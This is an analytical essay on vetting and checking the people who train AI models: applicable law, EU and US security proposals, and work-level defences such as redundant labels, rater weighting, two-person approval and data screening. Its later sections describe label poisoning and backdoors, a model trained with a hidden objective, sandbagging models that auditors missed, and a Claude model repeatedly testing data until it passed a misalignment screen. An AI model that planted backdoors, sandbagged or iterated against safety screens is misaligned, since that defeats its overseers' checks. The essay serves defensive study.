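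According to Just Security, US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company may therefore need to know an engineer's immigration status and apply for a license. But the rules don't count refugees, people with asylum or permanent residents as foreign persons, so they don't justify hiring only citizens. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum on export grounds. The department dropped the case in 2025.

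Defense contractors use technology control plans, which are written procedures specifying who may access which technology and on what conditions. A Just Security article recommends that AI companies adopt such plans and log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was not stored in any file. Chinese nationals are the hardest case, because the government's policy is to deny them licenses for military technical data. The article suggests excluding them from certain weapons tests, but not from access to models in general.

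Once the company has made a conditional offer, it may require a medical examination, including a psychological one, if it requires the same of everyone entering that kind of job. If it then withdraws the offer because of a disability, it must show that the reason is related to the job and necessary for the business.

The company may also pay an outside firm for a background report on the engineer. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, it must first tell her in writing and get her permission, and it must give her a copy before rejecting her because of the report. California bars credit checks for most jobs but allows them for jobs with access to trade secrets. That exception would cover this engineer but probably few raters.

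A second California law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, covers outside reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must disclose what the inquiry will cover, get written authorization and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. According to Just Security, he argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

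Lyons's concern is reasonable for the rare applicant who works for a foreign intelligence service, because a copy of the report would show that person what investigators know. For everyone else, the copy is the main chance to correct mistakes, such as the incomplete FBI records that led port workers to lose their jobs. Just Security proposes that the government hold the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation about access, or that Congress override the state procedures for a few defined roles. Either change would give a wrongly refused engineer less information for challenging the decision, so it would need to include an appeal to someone who can see the file.

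### After she starts work

The annual reviews in a nuclear program would be much harder to copy. An employer may require a medical examination of a current employee only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer usually needs objective evidence that the employee can't do the work or would endanger someone. The federal agency that enforces the disability law accepts periodic examinations for some public-safety workers, such as police officers and firefighters. An AI company would have to argue that work such as choosing training data is comparable. That might be plausible for someone who tests models for weapons knowledge, but it would be hard to defend for most fine-tuning staff.

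California courts have largely confined random drug testing to jobs where an impaired worker could hurt people. Since 2024, state law has protected most workers who use cannabis off duty, but it exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance.

AI companies cannot routinely polygraph their staff, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest a test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft, industrial espionage or sabotage, may ask an employee to take one if it reasonably suspects her and she had access to whatever was stolen or damaged. It must explain these grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand, and it cannot dismiss her for a failed test alone. The federal government may also test employees of certain defense and intelligence contractors, so an engineer could face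 a polygraph if her company took on classified work.

This exception allows a polygraph in roughly the situation where it works best, when the examiner can ask about a known event. A company could use the exception if it discovered a tampered dataset, but not if it only worried about sabotage.

Employers may generally monitor their own computer systems if they tell employees about it. California's privacy law lets employees, applicants and contractors find out what personal information a large company holds about them.

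Raters have fewer of these protections, because most federal employment laws, including the disability and polygraph acts, cover employees and job applicants but not true independent contractors. A supplier therefore has more legal freedom to screen its raters than an AI company has to screen its engineers, although screening raters is far less useful. That freedom depends on the raters really being independent contractors. Some raters have sued the suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI in California, claiming they were employees.

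Other laws protect raters whatever their status. A civil rights law from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it scans someone's face, and anyone whose rights it violates can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. A supplier that checks faces at random to stop account sharing would need this consent from each rater in the state.

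### A rater in Rotterdam

European privacy law does not distinguish between employees and contractors. The General Data Protection Regulation covers a rater in Rotterdam even if the supplier monitoring her is American.

Under the regulation, a private company may handle data on criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards. It can't rely on the rater's consent instead, and regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely to anything an employer asks for. The checks a supplier may run therefore vary from country to country.

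The Netherlands has a system that AI companies could use for sensitive roles. A government office compares a person's record with the risks of the job, then issues or refuses a certificate of good conduct. The employer never sees the record. This resembles Just Security's proposal for counterintelligence information, except that Dutch applicants can see the reasons for a refusal and contest it.

The regulation also restricts the use of data on health, political opinions, religion and union membership. A supplier would find it very hard to establish a lawful basis for sorting raters by their politics.

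Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering job applicants and applying to systems that use physical signals such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. In the EU, an AI interviewer like the one that questioned Katya could lawfully ask about her résumé but could not score how nervous she looked. The ban does not cover software that judges mood only from the words someone writes, though privacy law still applies. The safety exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout, so a company could hardly use it to look for aggrieved employees.

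The Platform Work Directive is the law that fits raters most closely. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Workers in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so they must wait for their parliament to act or rely on older law.

The directive covers companies that organize paid work through an online platform and use automated systems to monitor or manage the people who do it. Many suppliers of training data seem to fit that description. The main protections for people's data apply from the start of recruitment and extend to the self-employed:

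- A platform may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is not working or offering to work.
- It may not use them to infer political opinions, ethnic origin, migration status, health or union membership.
- It may compare a worker's face with the picture that worker supplied earlier, but may not search for a match in a database of many people.
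- A human being must decide whether to suspend or close an account. The worker can demand written reasons and a review.

These rules would allow a supplier to check identities repeatedly and count how many answers someone rated in ten minutes. They would stop it from letting software drop everyone a test flags, which is how most raters flagged by mistake would otherwise lose their work. But the directive covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect a rater in Nairobi, and a supplier that finds it burdensome can recruit elsewhere.

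### What governments ask of AI companies

The EU has also given AI companies their most specific instructions on vetting. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

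Companies that sign the chapter agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the parameters (weights) of an unreleased model, or who might reasonably obtain such access. They also agree to check people who have access to the systems that control access to the weights. They must train staff to recognize and report insider threats, check training data for signs of tampering, and review at least every six months who is authorized to reach the weights. A company can replace the listed measures if it can show that another method works at least as well and more efficiently.

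The chapter also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without defining it. The phrase probably means staged tests of behavior rather than the honesty questionnaires that employers give to applicants, because the chapter lists it alongside mock attacks on the company's network as a way to find out whether protections against insiders work. A tester might, for example, ask an engineer to skip an approval as a favor and see whether she refuses and reports the request. Such a test measures how people treat a particular rule, which is easier to justify than scoring their general honesty. But if employees found it sneaky, it could reduce the trust in the company that reporting depends on.

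The code doesn't override privacy law. A company with an office in a country that restricts criminal-record checks would still need a legal basis to run them there, and might have to rely on references, identity checks and tighter controls on access.

The United States offers AI companies help with vetting personnel but sets no standard for it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials until October 3 to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", intelligence sharing and joint red-team exercises. The memorandum does not require any company to take part or specify whom officials would vet and by what criteria.

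With government help, companies could learn a good deal more about the people they vet. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists seven kinds of information that the government now checks automatically for everyone it has vetted: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to an agency. A private company can buy information on crime, credit and public records, within the limits already described. It can search published sanctions lists but not the government's terrorism watchlist, it has no access to border records, and banks must keep their reports of suspicious transactions secret. Companies can't avoid these limits by requesting security clearances, because a federal agency has to sponsor each applicant and the job has to require access to sensitive or classified matters.

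Another part of the memorandum bears more directly on who shapes a model's behavior. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would cover retraining the model or changing its standing instructions, no matter who in the company ordered it. For this kind of harm, the White House chose to control changes rather than vet the people who make them. The rule protects only the national security agencies, and the public has no similar right to approve changes to the models it uses.

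### Proposals for graded vetting

Most proposals in the United States divide staff into levels and vet staff at the higher levels more closely. The most detailed is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels of protection that the research institute RAND defined for AI systems in 2024. It is meant to withstand a state that commits 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to a single operation.

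Under the draft, a company would give every position a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, based on the position's access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure.

| | Lowest level | Middle levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical access | Ordinary corporate systems | Increasingly sensitive systems | Custody of model weights |
| Background check | A long disclosure form, checked against sources open to private firms | The same; from level 4, also interviews with the person and references | As level 4 |
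| Repeat check | Every 18 months | More often at each level | Every 13 months |
| Obligations | Confidentiality; consent to monitoring | From level 3, reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs; from level 4, notice of travel | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

At least one person from the highest level would have to take part in any operation on the weights, and a second person would have to approve it. Two people would also have to be present in the secured areas at all times, much like the nuclear two-person rule.

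Parts of the draft conflict with the laws described above. Its disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for government clearances, which includes questions about mental health and drug use. A private employer could not ask applicants the medical questions before making an offer, or ask current staff without a good reason. Lying on the government form is a crime, but someone who lies on a company's version mainly risks losing the job. California also voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so restrictions on former staff there could do little more than protect secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois and the screening of people who are not US citizens as open questions. They doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a determined state, and suggest that companies may need government help or new laws.

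The highest level could also end up with too many people in it. Under the draft, only people at that level may enter a secured area without an escort, and all work on the protected network has to take place inside such areas, including any in a San Francisco office. A company would have to give most of its researchers the closest vetting or escort each of them. Either would strain a system meant to single out a few custodians.

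No one seems to run a program at this level yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to close the gap and lists personnel security among the program's needs. RAND has also defined another set of five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. This is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across documents, code, conversations and people's memories.

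*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, makes a broader proposal to adapt government background checks for employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, code, new techniques or research that affects national security. One version would extend full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles. A lighter version would use parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance.

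Gekker and colleagues say that ordinary commercial checks can't detect foreign intelligence contacts or vulnerability to blackmail. That is probably right, but a fuller investigation can miss them too, as it did with Ana Montes. They describe a government process that covers treatment for mental illness and may include a polygraph, and they acknowledge that not all of it would transfer to unclassified private work. They also warn that overly strict vetting could slow research and discourage talented people.

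The agenda indicates how much security specialists value vetting compared with other measures. Fourteen people at a workshop rated possible projects for importance, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. Enhanced background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Sharing information about incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The exact ranks mean little, because the panel was small and several of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell AI security services. Still, the panel ranked other projects above background checks even though its members had good reason to take insider threats seriously.

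### What the companies say they do

AI companies have begun to hire people to watch for insider threats. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation published on November 24. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security.

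The companies have also changed their buildings. OpenAI keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas and has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers argued for tighter limits on what employees can access after the recorder was found at OpenAI.

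Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI said only that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously. Neither statement gives the number of people vetted, the grounds for refusing someone or any means of appeal, so outsiders can't tell whether "strict" means something close to a security clearance or a careful commercial background check.

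Companies have been more specific about protecting weights. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorize access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. xAI's promises after the May 2025 edit to Grok are among the few that concern control over a model's behavior.

### Where raters and rule-writers fit

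Access to weights or secrets is a poor measure of how much someone can change a model's values. Grading people by that access makes sense if theft is the main worry, because a thief needs it. The table applies each scheme to three roles, assuming nobody has more access than the role requires.

| Scheme | What determines the vetting | Contract rater | Employee who runs training | Author of a specification or standing instructions |
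|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control it | No background check | Background check | No background check |
| SL5 draft | Access to the most capable models and critical infrastructure | Unclear; the company screens incoming data | A high level | Depends on access, not on authorship |
| Gekker and colleagues | Handling weights, training data, code, techniques or sensitive research | Perhaps, as someone who handles training data | Enhanced check | Perhaps, if the rules count as sensitive research |
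| Just Security | The harm that access could cause | Little or none | Closest scrutiny, if she can move weights or disable safeguards | Closer scrutiny, if the text can disable a safeguard |

xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025, but the chapter would not have required a background check on either of the employees behind the two edits to Grok unless they also had access to model weights. Someone can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions without that access. An engineer might be able to copy a model but not change it, while a colleague who can't see the weights can rewrite the instructions of the model that grades its answers. The EU code requires a check only on the engineer, although the colleague has more influence over what the model tells its users.

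Raters fall outside the schemes for a better reason, which is that they see a model's answers but never its weights, and a single rater on a large team can do little. The SL5 draft deals with them indirectly by treating all outside data as potentially hostile. The company would hold such data in a separate staging area until automatic screening had cleared it, and a person would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. The draft would also bar outside connections to a protected model, so raters couldn't chat with it from home. A company would have to bring some raters into its secured areas, send selected answers out to them, or use other models as judges.

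Outside red-teamers may see dangerous output from an unreleased model without ever having access to its parameters, so the background checks in the EU code wouldn't automatically cover them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on discussions with 39 experts about how companies could give outside evaluators secure access. Just Security proposes deeper vetting for employees who run weapons or hacking tests than for most others, and the same reasoning applies to outsiders who run them.

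A company could close part of the gap by grading positions for influence as well as access. It could adapt the Defense Department's "acting alone" criterion for bomb-grade material by asking whether the person in each position could change a released model's behavior without anyone else's approval. An engineer who could do so would hold a sensitive position even if she had never accessed the weights.

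Investigators who want to know whether someone would slant a model will be tempted to ask what she believes. Vetting for theft mostly avoids this risk, because investigators can ask about debts, contacts and copied files. European privacy law restricts the use of political opinions, and California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, but in many American states a private employer may reject an applicant for her politics. A company can avoid asking about beliefs by requiring a second person's approval for any change to a released model, so that no position is sensitive merely because its holder could alter the model alone.

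## Checking the work instead of the person

A company can correct a false label without knowing whether the rater took a bribe or was half asleep. Checking the work also catches bad labels caused by carelessness, hackers and people who would pass any background check. It does less harm to innocent people too, because when a check is mistaken, the company usually loses a good label rather than firing someone.

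### Test items and repeated items

The simplest check is to mix items whose answers the company already knows into each rater's work. Suppose a rater sees 20 of these, each with two possible answers, and must get at least 16 right. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, while a careful rater who gets 95% of items right passes 99.7% of the time. If one item in 20 is a test, the check adds about 5% to the cost of labeling.

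Test items do little against sabotage. A rater who lies only about one politician can pass every test item on other subjects. The items also need an agreed answer, so they can cover arithmetic or obvious abuse but not whether a joke goes too far.

For questions without an agreed answer, a company can check a rater's consistency by showing them the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for such repeats in existing data for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). One participant in the PRISM dataset gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

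Personal traits such as demographics and ideology explained almost none of this inconsistency, so screening people would not have found it. How a company should handle inconsistent raters is less clear. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those reversals may not have been corrections, since a rater who scores everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

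### When one vote decides

A company can also ask several raters about each item and take the majority's answer. With three raters per item, one bad rater decides the result only when the other two disagree.

InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, so we use a 27% disagreement rate for contested items and assume 5% for clear ones. If each honest rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That makes p about 84% for contested items and 97% for clear ones. With more labels per item, a bad rater decides the result only when the other raters split evenly. The table applies this to one bad rater among 40 who share the work equally.

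| Labels per item | Contested items he decides, of those he rates | Clear items he decides, of those he rates | Of all contested items | Of all clear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.5% | 0.0006% |

The last two columns fall more slowly because he rates more items as the number of labels per item rises. Going from one label to three cuts his control of clear items by more than four fifths but his control of contested items by only a fifth, so redundancy protects clear cases much better than disputed value judgments.

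The bad rater may have more influence on contested items than the table shows, because the table assumes that these items all divide raters to the same degree. If 54% of them split raters evenly and the rest were unanimous, two raters would still disagree 27% of the time, but even with nine labels, the bad rater would decide 15% of the contested items he rated.

Having several raters judge the same comparisons works well against a crude backdoor. A saboteur who writes his own prompts can supply every comparison that contains his trigger. But if the AI company sends those comparisons to two other raters, they will see an obviously harmful answer marked as better and outvote him about 95% of the time. They are much less likely to notice a slight preference for one company's products.

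Extra labels are expensive. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used nine annotators per task at 96 cents each. At that rate, two extra labels on each of 40,000 comparisons would cost about $77,000, while background checks on 40 raters, at an assumed $100 each, would cost $4,000. Extra labels also reduce honest errors, which background checks don't. A company could save money by collecting extra labels on only a tenth of its comparisons, but then nobody would check the rest.

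### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A majority vote counts every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. They devised it for patient records. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom and frustration, breaks it into four steps:

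1. Estimate the most likely answer to each item from everyone's labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those answers to estimate that rater's accuracy.
3. Work out the answers again, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For two answers that are equally likely at the outset, the weighting in step 3 is simple. A rater with accuracy a contributes a factor of a/(1 − a), and

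odds that A is right = product of the factors of those who chose A / product of the factors of those who chose B

Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy picks A, and two raters with 60% accuracy pick B. The odds in favor of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right even though it lost the vote. When step 2 runs again, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this item, and the other two get 0.2 each.

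If someone is right less than half the time, their vote for B is evidence for A, and at 10% accuracy it is strong evidence. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training with several sources of feedback, some of them systematically adversarial. A competent saboteur would lie less often, though. If he falsifies 20 comparisons out of 1,000, his overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. The company could estimate his accuracy separately for each topic, but each estimate would rely on fewer labels.

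*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference data from 227 raters. The raters' average score was 0.65, where guessing among "A", "B" and "tie" would give 0.33. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% under equal weighting, and Huang and colleagues left these out of training. They then gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed.

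A Llama model trained this way beat an older GPT-4 on 46.6% of hard questions, up from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimization. A Qwen model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Nobody had planted false labels, so these results show how well the method handles ordinary disagreement but not how well it handles sabotage.

The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very little. If a rater's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate based on 20 questions with known answers has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points. Many contractors on short projects would leave before the company had a useful estimate.

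The method also assumes that a right answer exists, so on contested questions it can count dissent as error, like the spam filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested. And it assumes that, for a given right answer, raters make their mistakes independently, according to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021). *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption on the grounds that crowdworkers generally don't know each other and live far apart. But raters who share a chat channel may influence one another, and strangers can make identical mistakes by using the same chatbot. If three of five raters copy one chatbot, they always agree, so the method scores them as nearly perfect and marks down the two honest raters.

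*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that no way of combining a group's feedback can reveal the truth on subjects where most of the group is hostile, and that outside audits are necessary. For a company, that means having trusted staff directly judge a random sample of the items.

### Caps and records

A cap limits how much of the data any one person can supply. In the experiments with poisoned labels, planting a backdoor on a single topic required poisoning about 3% of the comparisons. If nobody may supply more than 0.5%, at least six people would have to work together. The cap has to apply to each topic separately, or a saboteur could use his whole allowance on one topic. If a fixed number of false labels is enough regardless of the dataset's size, the company should cap the number of labels per person instead of the share.

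Capping each rater's share of the labels has drawbacks. Anthropic's twenty most prolific raters supplied about 4% each in 2022, and a cap of 0.5% would have required at least 200 people. The company would have known each rater less well and had fewer labels per person to estimate accuracy from. A cap is also useless if one person can open several accounts, so it depends on identity checks.

Keeping a record of who made each label costs very little and lets a company recheck or remove everything a suspect rater produced. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic banned a small number of raters in 2022 for very poor work, and without records it would have had trouble finding the rest of their labels. The records can use pseudonyms, with the supplier holding the names, which also protects raters whose labels might reveal their politics. Huang and colleagues found that many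 public datasets have no rater identifiers. A company that trains on those datasets can't remove one person's work.

Records can also help trace a known backdoor. The company trains a small model without the labels from half of the raters. If the backdoor disappears, the culprit is in the excluded half, and if not, in the other half. Halving the remaining suspects in this way would narrow 4,000 raters down to one in 12 rounds, provided that only one person was responsible and that a small model trained on all the labels also has the backdoor.

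### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Some training methods limit the effect of false labels without identifying them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that measures how different the two answers in each comparison are. It then removes the K comparisons with the largest differences, where K is the greatest number of false labels the company expects, because reversing a label has the most effect when the answers are very different.

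The test used 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed. When the attacker had reversed the most influential labels, the method cut the distance between the poisoned model and a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018 (0 means identical). Against an attacker steering the model toward a chosen behavior, the best version of the method came only 9.3% closer to the clean model than a similar method that removed nothing.

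This is a poor defense against a lone rater. Reversing 30% of the labels would take 12 liars on a team of 40, and Yang and colleagues found that when fewer labels are false, the defense can do more damage than the attack. The company also has to choose K carefully, because it loses the mathematical guarantee if K is too low and throws away good data if K is too high. The main experiments also used a much simpler model than a chatbot.

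Mandal et al. (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, take a more cautious approach. They estimate a range of rewards that could explain the data, then train the model to do well under the worst of them. They say their methods are the first of this kind with provable guarantees, which hold if the data cover enough of the relevant behavior. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models check each other's data. This raised scores on a standard test by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy, but noise isn't aimed at a particular result, as sabotage is. *SAFER* (2025) observes that most research on poisoned preferences demonstrates the weakness but doesn't systematically explore how to detect or repair it.

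A simpler measure is to buy different kinds of data from different suppliers. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, the reward model was about 72% accurate on ordinary comparisons with or without the planted data, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. But when a reward model trained on clean data ranked the poisoned main model's answers, it selected few planted ones until they made up most of the main model's output. A dishonest supplier of demonstrations would therefore achieve much less if another supplier provided the comparisons.

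Companies can also train models with rewards based on fixed rules, such as rewarding a program that passes its tests. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), this leaves no human preference labels to poison. But an employee still writes the rules and could slant them.

### A second person's approval

The main check on employees is a rule, borrowed from nuclear weapons work, that two people must approve anything critical. The company's software would block any change to training data, rewards or standing instructions until a second qualified person had approved it. Employees could not approve their own changes or edit the record of them. Software has to enforce the rule because, according to xAI, someone got around its review process in May 2025.

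The best available test of whether reviewers notice sabotage had discouraging results. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, reports an experiment with 11 sabotaged sets of code from AI safety research. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best AI reviewer scored 0.77, and people with AI help scored slightly lower. The polygraph scored 0.86 on the same kind of scale in laboratory studies.

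A reviewer still has advantages over a polygraph examiner. Colleagues can run a suspicious line of code to find out what it does, but an examiner has no similar way to test a suspicious heartbeat. Reviewing one small change should also be easier than searching a whole project. But the result casts doubt on the earlier illustration, in which review stopped nine sabotage attempts in ten. If review stops only half, and the other assumptions stay the same, screening an engineer is worth up to $2,500 instead of $500.

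Review takes a moderate amount of staff time. If 300 fine-tuning staff each make two important changes a week, and each change takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews add up to 150 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs. The company has to allow for that time because a hurried reviewer will approve almost anything.

Two employees could agree to approve each other's changes. If the software picks the reviewer at random from the other 299 employees, an author has about one chance in 300 of getting the accomplice. If only five people, including the author, understand the code, the chance is one in four. The company should also keep a record of rejected and withdrawn changes, or the author could keep resubmitting a change until the software picked the accomplice.

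### Looking for hidden aims

A company can also examine the finished model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the known errors of reward models. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. The three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

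This suggests that auditors need much more access than the public has. It is weaker evidence that audits would catch a real saboteur, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that described the reward models' errors. The exercise also used only one model, so it could not show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound one. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since announced an open copy of the model that others can use to test their methods.

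Later results have been less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Lamerton and Roger's testers also missed the narrow loyalty that the two had planted. *Conditional misalignment* reports that when developers mix harmful training data with good data, the model may misbehave only in certain contexts and still pass standard tests. A clean audit is therefore fairly good evidence against a broad change of character but weak evidence against a narrow one.

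### Screening the data

Companies screen training data for harmful content before they use it, and better screens are possible. In *Alignment Forecasting*, researchers had models forecast which examples would cause misalignment, then removed those examples. The public dataset they used had already passed OpenAI's filter. Across four models, the forecasts did at least as well as any other filter the researchers tried, so the forecasts identified some harmful examples that OpenAI's filter had missed.

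Some harmful data looks harmless to anyone who reads it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way. The effect seems to require both models to start from the same base, so it is a greater danger when a company trains on its own models' output than when it buys human work.

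A screen is even weaker against someone who can test attempts against it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They let Claude test its data against the screen, and it succeeded after repeated attempts. They deliberately designed the setup to favor the attacking model, and the screen is only one of Anthropic's defenses.

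A screen is much easier to beat with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, someone with 10 attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and someone with 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. A contractor usually gets few attempts and little feedback, while an engineer with access to the screen could run it hundreds of times and see each result. A company should therefore limit who can run the screen and keep a record of every rejected batch.

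### What these checks leave uncovered

The table sets the checks in this section beside personnel screening. Its ratings are judgments.

| Harm | Best check on the work | What vetting people adds |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or random labels | Test items and repeated items | Little |
| One rater's lies on clear questions | Several labels per item | Little |
| One rater's slant on disputed questions | Caps, and spot checks by staff | Little, unless the company asks about opinions |
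| An engineer's unauthorized change | A second person's approval | Something, since reviewers miss a good deal |
| A harmful change that executives order | Published instructions and outside audits | Nothing, if the executives control the vetting |
| Collusion | Random assignment and outside audits | Something, if the people share a sponsor or an identity |
| Leaks | Limits on access | More than for any other harm here |

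Assigning raters to items at random limits the damage from a small conspiracy fairly well. If two of 40 raters work together and the company randomly assigns three raters to each item, only 0.4% of items get both of them. If eight of the 40 work together, or use the same chatbot, about 10% of items get at least two of them, who can then outvote any honest rater. A supplier that provides the whole team could corrupt every rater, so some of the labels should come from elsewhere.

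Leaks are the largest gap in checking the work. A red-teamer who memorizes instructions for a weapon leaves no false label or altered file for a colleague to find, so the company still has to decide whom to trust.
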